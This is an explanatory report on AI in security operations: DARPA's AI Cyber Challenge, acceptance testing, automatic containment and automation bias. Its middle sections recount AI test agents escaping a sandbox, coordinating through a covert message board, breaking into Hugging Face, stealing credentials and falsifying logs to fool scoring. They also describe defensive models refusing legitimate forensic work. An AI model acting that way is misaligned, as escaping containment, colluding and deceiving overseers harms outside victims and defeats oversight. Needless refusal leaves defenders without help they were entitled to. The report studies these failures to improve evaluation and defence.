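The evidence that AI helps defenders find and repair software flaws is stronger. The best comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on copies of real open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

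Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems submitted a repair in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later put that number at 25, of which the systems repaired 12.

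DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* originally gave a total of 70 planted flaws, which put the share found at 77%, but the organisers later corrected the total. DARPA also advertises a cost of about $152 per task, but the presentation defines this as the cost of each successful submission, and several teams could submit the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, not counting two years of the developers' work.

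The contest gave one to two points for an input that triggers a flaw, for example by crashing the program, and three to six for a working repair. Requiring proof gives this work a great advantage over log analysis, because anyone can run the input and see whether the program crashes. A security operations center can't confirm as easily that a login was harmless.

The systems were also useful outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. One team, FuzzingBrain, lists 62 discoveries in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. These are the team's own figures, but a maintainer's confirmation is much better evidence than a count of alerts.

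Some of the success did not depend on AI. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws using only fuzzing, a conventional technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models. A buyer needs the same comparison, because a tool that finds 50 flaws may add little if the company's existing scanner already finds 45 of them.

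Reliability affected the ranking more than skill did. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for Trail of Bits, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to which systems kept running. Two leading systems performed worse after a stage in which a single large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. A third stopped when its central computer ran out of memory.

The main reason for caution is that repairs can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the same flaws and had experts read every repair that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 38% of the repairs from a 2025 version of Claude Code and 46% from a simpler agent. Some repairs hid a crash without fixing its cause, for instance by limiting how many times an endless loop could repeat. Others changed what the program did, and one made an image library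 produce the wrong colours at edges. Two of the more accurate finalists did better, but 16% and 21% of their repairs were still wrong.

Errors also mattered less in the contest than they would in a software project. A team whose submissions were right only half the time lost 6% of its points on that task, while a maintainer who receives one bad repair for every good one has to read them all. In June 2026, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* described a "firehose of security findings" that overstretched maintainers had to sort. Trail of Bits engineers, working with OpenAI's models, had found hundreds of bugs in a week and filed 64 proposed changes and 51 reports across 19 projects. Tools like these clearly help defenders if someone has time to check the results.

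### An acceptance test

A buyer can use these results to design its own test. Suppose a company with 4,000 computers is considering a tool that closes harmless alerts and isolates infected machines.

The company should start by writing down the product's task and the errors that would do harm. The worst errors are closing an alert about a real attack and isolating a machine that the business cannot do without. Others include sending confidential logs to the wrong place and failing during an attack. The company should set a limit for each error before the vendor demonstrates the product, because people may be tempted to relax a limit once a product they all like has exceeded it.

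The company next reviews the tool's data flows and permissions, before the tool receives any real data. It lists what the tool reads, which of those fields an outsider can write to, where the data goes, and what each credential allows. This review costs little and can rule out a product straight away. It could have shown the financial firm in Patel's example that its tool was able to query payroll data.

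The company should replay its own past incidents through the product, along with harmless alerts in roughly the proportion it normally sees. It should run its existing rules on the same records to see what the product adds. It should also run each case several times, because the model may not always give the same verdict. Unpublished incidents are best, since the model cannot have seen them in training.

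Few companies have had enough incidents to prove that a tool rarely misses attacks. If a tool catches all 30 attacks in a replay, its true miss rate could still be 10%, because a tool with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9^30). To rule out a miss rate of 1% with similar confidence, it would have to catch about 300 attacks in a row. The company can add simulated attacks, but these may be easier to detect than real ones. False alarms are much easier to measure because harmless events are plentiful. If the tool flags none of 300,000 representative harmless events, its false alarm rate is probably below 0.001%.

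A replay also contains only the attacks that the company noticed at the time. To imitate an intrusion that the existing rules would miss, the company should remove the original alert for some of these attacks and check whether the tool still finds them in the raw logs.

After that, skilled testers should attack the tool over several days, adapting to its answers. They should know how the product works and see each verdict. The log experiments showed that blunt commands alone are a poor test. The company should judge the tool by the attack that succeeds most often. The testers need a copy of the system with no working credentials and no route to the internet, because a security test can harm outsiders.

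If the tool passes the earlier tests, the company runs it beside the existing process for a month or two without letting it act. Analysts should record their own verdict before they see the tool's, because automation bias will otherwise make them agree with it too often. Senior staff then examine the disagreements and a random sample of the alerts that both dismissed. A company that suffers one real intrusion a month will learn a lot about false alarms in this period but very little about missed attacks, so it should stage some attacks without warning the analysts. It should also flood the tool with alerts to see whether it keeps working, since several systems in DARPA's final did not.

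The company can then give the tool limited authority, with thresholds for extending or withdrawing it. It might let the tool isolate up to five ordinary laptops an hour, but no servers. If the company wants nine in ten isolations to be right, and attacks are as rare as in the calculation above, the tool can wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. The company might extend the tool's authority if it stays within that limit for three months, and withdraw it the same day if the tool isolates a critical machine or closes an alert about a real intrusion.

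The company should repeat the tests after every update, and test a newly connected tool as carefully as a new model or prompt. Connecting the product to the helpdesk, for example, may let anyone who can email the company write text that the product reads. Running a small set of recorded attacks every night can also reveal a change that the vendor did not announce. The company should keep these attacks private and replace some of them regularly, so that neither the vendor nor the company's own staff tune the product to pass them.

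### Who should do the testing

The vendor knows the product best and can run far more tests than any customer, but it wants to sell the product and decides which results to publish. Buyers care about the errors that matter in practice, but few have staff who can attack a language model skilfully, and a cloud service may not let them see which model they are testing.

After Skylight's disclosure, BlackBerry asked SE Labs, a company that assesses security products, to test the latest version of CylancePROTECT and check the repair. An independent test is better evidence than the vendor's own assurance, but BlackBerry chose the laboratory, the version and the main question. A buyer who reads such a report should therefore ask who paid for it, whether the vendor could have stopped its publication, and whether the testers tried new attacks or only repeated the known one.

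Public benchmarks, too, come from people with a stake in the results. Staff at Meta and CrowdStrike created CyberSOCEval, and Meta's Llama models drafted most of the questions, which Deason and colleagues admit may favour those models. Most of the researchers behind ExCyTIn-Bench work at Microsoft, and its logs come from Microsoft products, although models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top places. Members of the winning team and contest organisers helped write the analysis of DARPA's contest.

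Publishing a benchmark's questions and code lets others find mistakes. A Microsoft group found a bug in CyberSOCEval's malware test, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025. But a published benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. Wu and colleagues considered this unlikely for their benchmark because it was new, but the risk grows as a benchmark ages. DARPA's organisers avoided most of the problem by planting new flaws. They could do this because they had a large budget and needed to keep the flaws secret only until the contest ended.

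It is probably best for the vendor and an outside laboratory to divide the work. The vendor would publish its full results, including the failures, and give the laboratory enough access to attack the product properly. The laboratory would keep its attacks secret and change them for each test. Something similar already happens with flaws found by AI. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, brought in an outside organisation to handle the real flaws from DARPA's contest, and that organisation chose the security firm Ada Logics to verify them and report them to the projects.

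The buyer still has to replay its own past incidents through the tool and run it alongside its analysts, because nobody else has its data. A small company could do this through the provider that already monitors its systems, or share the cost with others in its industry. If it can't do either, it can use the tool for advice and leave containment to people.

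## The Hugging Face intrusion: a security test that escaped and defensive models that refused

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a major public library of AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used AI to investigate, but the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work.

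### How the test reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, to measure the most they could do. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages and had internet access.

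OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used the package service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

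The agents found working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. From 11 July they combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system.

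According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The two accounts are compatible because the code and credentials belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers. But the number of datasets is a poor measure of how far the agents got.

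The same timeline covers about 17,600 actions and starts on 9 July, two days before the break-in. In those two days the agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base for the attack.

Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents went into Hugging Face mostly for clues about how the test was scored. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded at first that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Many agents had already worked out their flags from published material, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

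### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before 11 July. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage are unaware of the message board |
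| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a scan of the internal network | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the package service, and staff find that somebody has gained administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
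| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | It tells Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later |

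The monitoring worked on 27 June, but the person who received the alert correctly identified its cause and still let the test continue, probably because an agent scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking ability. After the outage, OpenAI fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming.

The alert on 19 July was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and only the investigation that followed led to Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might have identified the source on its own.

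### Why a realistic test is dangerous

A test of cyber ability has to use a capable model, few restrictions and ordinary tools, or it will underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model. Those conditions also make the test dangerous. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its released products. But OpenAI was testing what the models could do without such safeguards.

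The package service illustrates this trade-off. Programmers constantly download other people's software, so an agent that can't is at an unrealistic disadvantage. An evaluator can instead load the likely packages in advance, but this takes more work and will sometimes leave an agent without something it needs. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment.

The difficulty of the tasks added to the danger. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more computing effort to spend on a task were also more likely to end up on the board.

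An evaluator could therefore limit how long an agent may keep trying, and accept "this task is impossible" as an answer. Confirming that each task has a solution before using it would be better than deleting every task that no model has solved. The first model to solve such a task shows a new ability, which is what the test is meant to detect.

The agents' own judgement was a poor safeguard. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in.

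### What a hazardous test requires

No system that the agent can reach should have a route to live systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described its environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection, but the package service did, and the agents made it send requests for them. Before each test, somebody should try to escape the environment through every service in it, and try again whenever a service changes.

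The test environment should contain only dummy credentials, which give no access to real systems and raise an alarm when anyone uses them. OpenAI's agents all shared one real credential for the package service, and in June they used it to gain administrator rights. Dummy credentials would not have protected Hugging Face once the agents were on the internet, because Hugging Face's users had leaked the 14 credentials the agents found there.

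Monitoring should run outside the environment, where the agent cannot alter it. Many of the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. On 19 July the agents also read 956 secrets from an OpenAI store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

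The evaluator also needs a way to stop everything at once, and should rehearse it. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents read the 956 secrets and took control of a machine outside their container. On 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. A good stop mechanism cuts off every run from outside the environment, and the person on duty is allowed to use it before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

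Someone has to be responsible for each of these tasks. OpenAI ran this test itself, without ExploitGym's creators, yet what one team saw in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. Such gaps are more likely with an outside contractor, because the developer knows the model, the contractor may control the environment, and each can assume the other is watching. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI classed incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, an AI evaluation company, as separate from this one. A contract with an outside tester should name who checks the isolation, who watches the test, who can stop it without asking the other party, and who informs any victims.

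An evaluator needs to warn victims quickly, even before it is certain. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. On 26 May, in unrelated research, OpenAI's agents had used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had traced that activity then, it could have told Hugging Face about the leaked credentials more than six weeks before the break-in. An early notice can simply list the accounts and addresses involved, which is enough for the victim to start cancelling credentials.

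### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk tests to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a monitor must also read the model's written reasoning. The monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Had this rule applied on 27 June, the burden of proof would have been on whoever wanted to continue the test.

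OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after using lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its systems. According to SANS, it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

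OpenAI's repairs have received much less independent checking than the incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's planned repairs were outside their scope, and they did not see the company's technical report before it was published. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings and suggest improvements, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser.

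The reports published on 26 August therefore included no independent evidence that OpenAI's new controls work. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to examine that question in future incidents and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Why the defenders' models refused

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that linking several of those alerts revealed the break-in. AI helped detect the attack, but late. Several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or combined them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the full report by the IT company noze. The agents first extracted secrets early on Saturday 11 July, and the security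 team cut off their access on Monday, more than two days later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, including at weekends.

Hugging Face gave the attack log to AI models to build a timeline of what the agents had done, list the stolen credentials, and tell real damage from decoys. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because of their safety restrictions. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

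A provider's safeguards screen requests mainly by their text. An investigator trying to learn what a malicious program does and a criminal trying to improve it would submit the same program, and both can claim to be defending a company. A safeguard strict enough to block the criminal therefore also blocks the investigator. In this case the safeguard restricted only the defender, because OpenAI had switched off the equivalent filters for the attacking agents.

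Such refusals are most likely during a serious intrusion, which produces far more malicious code and commands than ordinary alerts do. A product may therefore work for months and then fail when the defender most needs it. Buyers should test for this by including real attack material in the acceptance test. The product should also mark anything the model refuses as unexamined and send it to a person. Otherwise, an intruder could hide an attack by making it look dangerous enough that the model refuses to analyze it.

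### Verified access, a local model or manual work

Defenders can ask a model provider for verified access, which means the provider checks who they are and relaxes some restrictions. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the intrusion. Verified access addresses the cause of the refusals, because the provider no longer has to infer the user's purpose from the text. Defenders should apply before they need the access and check which kinds of material the model will still refuse.

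Verified accounts add risk because they are valuable to criminals, who can steal one to get a capable model with fewer restrictions. The evidence also leaves the organisation, along with any working passwords it contains. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models for the analysis in the days before 20 July, it would have been sending the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in, and neither company would have known.

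A local model avoids these problems. No provider can block it or switch it off, and the evidence stays inside the organisation. Hugging Face reports that GLM-5.2 let it do in hours analysis that would usually take days, and advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident. It has published no error rate for the analysis, but its findings have some outside support. Hugging Face had already identified and replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files.

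A local model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, and it needs expensive hardware. It may also be easier to manipulate, as the open-weight Llama 3.3 was in Shah's tests. The organisation should therefore run the local model on a separate machine, with a read-only copy of the evidence, no credentials and no internet connection. Isolation also keeps the model away from the intruder, who could misuse one with few restrictions. The organisation should download the model in advance and record its hash, because an attack may affect the library it comes from, as this one could have.

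The remaining option is to work by hand, which needs no model but is slow. At one minute per action, a single analyst would need 293 hours, or about 37 working days, to review all 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's software grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would still take 13 working days at a minute each. People in a hurry are also likely to rely on simple searches. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding the agents' messages revealed.

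But the most urgent steps don't depend on a full analysis. A team can disconnect the affected machines and, as Trivy's users had to, cancel every credential those machines could reach without knowing which ones the intruder took. It can follow a written procedure for this while a local model analyzes the logs. For questions the local model answers badly, the team can use verified access. The team should rehearse this once or twice a year with a recorded attack and the usual AI service switched off. Analysts who have long relied on AI may have forgotten how to search the logs themselves.

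## Automatic containment and the people who approve it

Disconnecting a computer takes seconds, so most of the delay in containing an intrusion comes before somebody decides to do it, as happened at Hugging Face. Some products remove this delay by acting without approval. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption, for example, can cut off a computer or suspend an account before anyone has read the alert.

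### What triggers Microsoft's attack disruption

According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies and restricts the accounts and devices the attacker controls. One suspicious sign, such as a connection to a bad address, is not meant to be enough to trigger a restriction. The feature uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models. Microsoft's overview does not describe the input to those models, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether text written by an attacker could influence a decision.

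Some of the restrictions are much more severe than others. In the table, Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a company's own servers, and Entra ID is its system for managing accounts in the cloud.

| Action | Effect | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks traffic to and from a suspicious device | The rest of the network |
| Contain IP address (preview) | Protects other computers from a device that does not run Defender | On critical systems, traffic that the more selective blocking lets through |
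| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts most of a computer's network traffic for a limited time | Its connection to security services |
| Contain user | Makes protected computers refuse the account's attempts to reach them | The account itself, which stays enabled |
| Disable user | Suspends the account in Active Directory or Entra ID | Nothing that needs the account |

Microsoft claims a precision of at least 99% for containment, meaning that no more than one in 100 of the detections behind these actions is wrong. That is far higher than the 9% precision of the tool in the earlier calculation. But this is Microsoft's own figure, published without the number of cases behind it. It is also an average, so a customer with unusual software might see more mistakes, and precision does not measure how many attacks the feature misses. For AI security tools in general, OODA Loop's *The best defense against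 AI attacks* cites a 2026 SANS survey of 536 professionals, in which 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how an administrator can exclude particular accounts, device groups and IP addresses. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens the protection. If an attacker took over an excluded account, Defender would not suspend it automatically, so people have to watch excluded accounts more closely than others. To turn the whole feature off, a customer has to open a support case, and still receives the alerts once it is off.

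The settings for device groups are easy to misread. Three of the five levels are labelled "Semi" and require a person to approve some or all repairs, but Microsoft notes that attack disruption still acts without approval at those levels. Only "No automated response" exempts a group from attack disruption, and it also affects Defender's other automated investigations. A hospital that chose "Semi - require approval for all folders" for its ward computers might therefore wrongly believe that somebody would approve every isolation.

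### A milder alternative

Darktrace, a British security company, sells an autonomous response tool that learns how each user and device normally behaves and reacts to departures from that. Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes a case in which the tool proposed blocking one device's connections to a single address and port, which would have left the device otherwise working. The tool can also quarantine a device completely.

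Unusual behaviour is often innocent, so a tool that relies on it needs to take mild actions to limit the harm from its mistakes. Microsoft requires stronger evidence before taking more severe action. A customer comparing the two approaches should therefore ask how often each tool is wrong and what it does when it is wrong.

Darktrace also offers a "human confirmation" mode, in which the tool recommends an action and waits for a person to approve it. Microsoft's documentation describes no such mode for attack disruption. Customers can limit Darktrace's tool to certain times, devices or events, and Darktrace says that many move from confirmation to full autonomy within weeks. In Darktrace's *Keep the car running*, a customer, the motoring organisation AAA Washington, says that it started in confirmation mode and found the recommendations accurate, and that the tool never took a step as drastic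 as quarantining a device. Darktrace chose to publish this account, so it shows that such results are possible but not how common they are.

### The case for speed

Intruders usually start on one machine and then move to others. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average to make that first move, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It calls this interval the breakout time. That average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. CrowdStrike sells products for responding quickly, so it has an interest in reporting short times, but it is plausible that intruders are getting faster.

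Once an intruder has moved to a second machine, the defender has at least two machines to isolate and more accounts to check. The 29 minutes include the time it takes to notice the intrusion, so if the first alert comes after 15 minutes, the analyst has 14 minutes left in an average case. In the fastest case, no person could have responded in time, and even Blackpoint's agent would have been too late at its advertised average of just under two minutes.

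Microsoft describes an attack in which, about 30 minutes after the activity began, the attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt a company's computers from a device that did not run Defender. Defender had already contained the account, so the computers it protected were safe. The attackers tried again later that day with other accounts, and Defender again protected the computers that ran it. In the Darktrace case, the tool was in confirmation mode, so it recommended a block when the suspicious download began but could not impose one. The device went on to contact the same server again. Both vendors chose examples that favour automatic action, but waiting for approval can give an attack time to continue.

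### When the defence does the damage

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automatic action was too risky.

Whether a security tool should lock an account or isolate a machine without a person's approval depends on what would stop working. Most office workers can manage without email until the morning, but a hospital pharmacist on a night shift may not be able to dispense medicine without an account. Isolating the server that holds patient records would force every ward onto paper. In a factory, isolating the computer that controls a production line could stop the line, and some industrial processes are slow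 to restart or dangerous to interrupt.

Routine activity can look like an attack. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern. A tool that made the same error and was authorized to act on its alerts could have cut off the backup server every night. The company might then have discovered during a ransomware attack that it had no recent backups.

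An attacker can also cause a stoppage on purpose. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. Automatic containment widens this weakness, because an attacker who makes a computer look compromised can get the company's own tool to disconnect it. Some of Nakajima's attacks cast suspicion on innocent items, and an intruder might do the same to administrators' accounts to lock the administrators out shortly before the main attack.

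Microsoft's practice of combining several sources makes this harder because the attacker has to plant false signs in more than one place. It does not help if the intruder really controls an important account and misuses it openly. Suspending the account would then be correct, but the organisation would still lose whatever depended on it.

An organisation can limit the damage in advance. It can keep an emergency administrator account that the tool has no right to disable, with the password stored offline and an alarm on any use. On essential systems, it can let the tool block a single connection but not isolate the machine. It can also cap the number of automatic actions per hour. The response to fast-spreading ransomware would soon reach the cap, so the tool should phone someone at that point rather than just stop.

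### One analyst and 40 requests an hour

A person who approves each containment action can catch mistaken ones, but needs enough time to consider each request. Suppose a tool sends an analyst 40 requests an hour, and a proper decision takes three minutes. The analyst can decide only 20 an hour, so after two hours 40 requests are still waiting, which is another two hours' work. To keep up, the analyst would have to decide each request in 90 seconds, half the time a proper decision takes.

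The delay becomes dangerous well before the two hours are up. The queue grows by 20 an hour, so ten requests are waiting after half an hour. If the analyst takes them in order, a new request then waits 30 minutes, slightly longer than the average breakout time. Putting urgent requests first would help, but the order would depend on the tool's own estimates of urgency, which may be wrong.

A second analyst would raise the capacity to 40 requests an hour, exactly the number that arrive. The queue would still grow, because requests come in bursts and people take breaks. Three analysts would have some time to spare. But keeping one seat filled day and night takes about five people who each work 35 hours a week, so three seats take about 15. Reducing the number of requests is much cheaper. If the tool handled the 28 least consequential ones without approval, the remaining 12 would take one analyst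 36 minutes of each hour.

A majority of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to humans. That is sensible for a tool that raises alerts, but when a tool requests containment, false alarms lengthen the approval queue and leave less time for each check.

### How often people catch a tool's mistakes

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the study with the most direct view of a working SOC, but it does not settle the matter. It examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the monitoring company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% asked for help with commands, mostly to learn what a command did, and 22% concerned the wording of reports and messages. The analysts mainly used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. But they had volunteered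 for the trial and chose when to ask. The study also did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether the analysts noticed wrong ones.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft that did measure this. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group saw the verdicts of Microsoft's phishing agent with a short reason for each, a control group worked without AI, and a third group received the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue by labelling one harmless email "malicious" and one malicious email "harmless".

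The table shows how many analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same verdict anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

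A false "harmless" verdict more than doubled the share of analysts who missed a malicious email. A false "malicious" verdict made little difference, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept such verdicts without checking them. However, with only about 50 people in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect a fairly large effect.

The payment scheme partly explains why analysts trusted the "harmless" verdicts. Bono told them that 95% of these verdicts were correct, and paid them partly by score, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. On the 20 emails marked harmless, the group that saw the verdicts gained about four points over the control group by raising fewer false alarms, and lost about one by missing more attacks. Agreeing with the agent was therefore a good strategy in the trial, but it would be a bad one in a company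 where a single missed email can do far more harm than four false alarms.

Bono recommends that people not review "harmless" verdicts, since they would mostly agree with them, and Microsoft's product closes those emails itself. This saves a great deal of time. But the analysts who saw the false verdicts still caught 54% of the planted attacks, and they would catch none in emails the product had already closed. A company could instead give analysts a random sample of the closed emails with the verdict hidden. The control group, which worked without seeing verdicts, caught 83%.

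For containment, the "malicious" verdicts matter more because a request to isolate a computer depends on one. Suppose a tool makes 100 requests, of which 80 are justified, and analysts respond as they did in the trial. They approve 70 of the justified requests and 11 of the 20 mistaken ones, so the review stops nine mistaken actions and ten justified ones. If the tool were right 99% of the time, as Microsoft claims for attack disruption, the same analysts would stop about 12 justified actions and, on average, less than one mistaken action.

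Judging emails differs from judging containment requests, and the trial's analysts had only a folder of evidence for each email. Analysts in a company could also phone the employee or the person who runs the server. Still, the calculation suggests that an approval step adds little unless the approver knows something the tool does not. It also shows why a high approval rate is hard to interpret. The analysts in the example approve 81 of the 100 requests, but the approval rate alone wouldn't show that they approve more than half of the mistaken ones.

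In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues tested 58 people and found that help from a language model led to fewer false alarms in phishing detection and fewer missed attacks in intrusion detection. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports on another study, in which people with a model's help did better on routine tasks but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones. These results are compatible, because a tool that is usually right improves the average result even if people also follow its occasional wrong suggestions.

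The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work. A screen that lets an analyst approve with one click but requires a written reason to refuse would encourage the same behaviour.

However, automation bias is not inevitable. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many participants in those nine studies were paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their real work. But Bono's participants, who were professionals doing a familiar job, still missed far more attacks after a false "harmless" verdict.

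Habit may make the problem worse over time, and a short experiment cannot measure this effect. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that people who find a tool reliable skip one review, and "then they skip it again and again". A few interviewees admitted that they do not always check a model's output.

### Whether better design can rescue oversight

The AI Now Institute concludes from its work on coding agents that "human oversight is not enough". It argues that people working under time pressure suffer from automation bias and "prompt fatigue", the weariness from answering too many requests, and cannot intervene meaningfully. It advises against agents that depend on human oversight, even those with tighter restrictions.

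The analyst with 90 seconds per request is a good example of what AI Now fears. But AI Now's argument is about agents that can run almost any command, where the approver has to recognise a harmful command that looks ordinary. A containment tool can be limited to a short list of actions, most of them reversible. The approver then has an easier decision, such as whether to cut off a particular laptop, and a mistake usually does less harm.

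Design can also make people more careful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research from other fields in which people were less likely to follow an AI's wrong recommendation if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone, and they can make people trust a wrong answer more. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying the AI's advice can lead people to rely on it too little, and they suggest that investigation tools should show evidence rather than recommendations.

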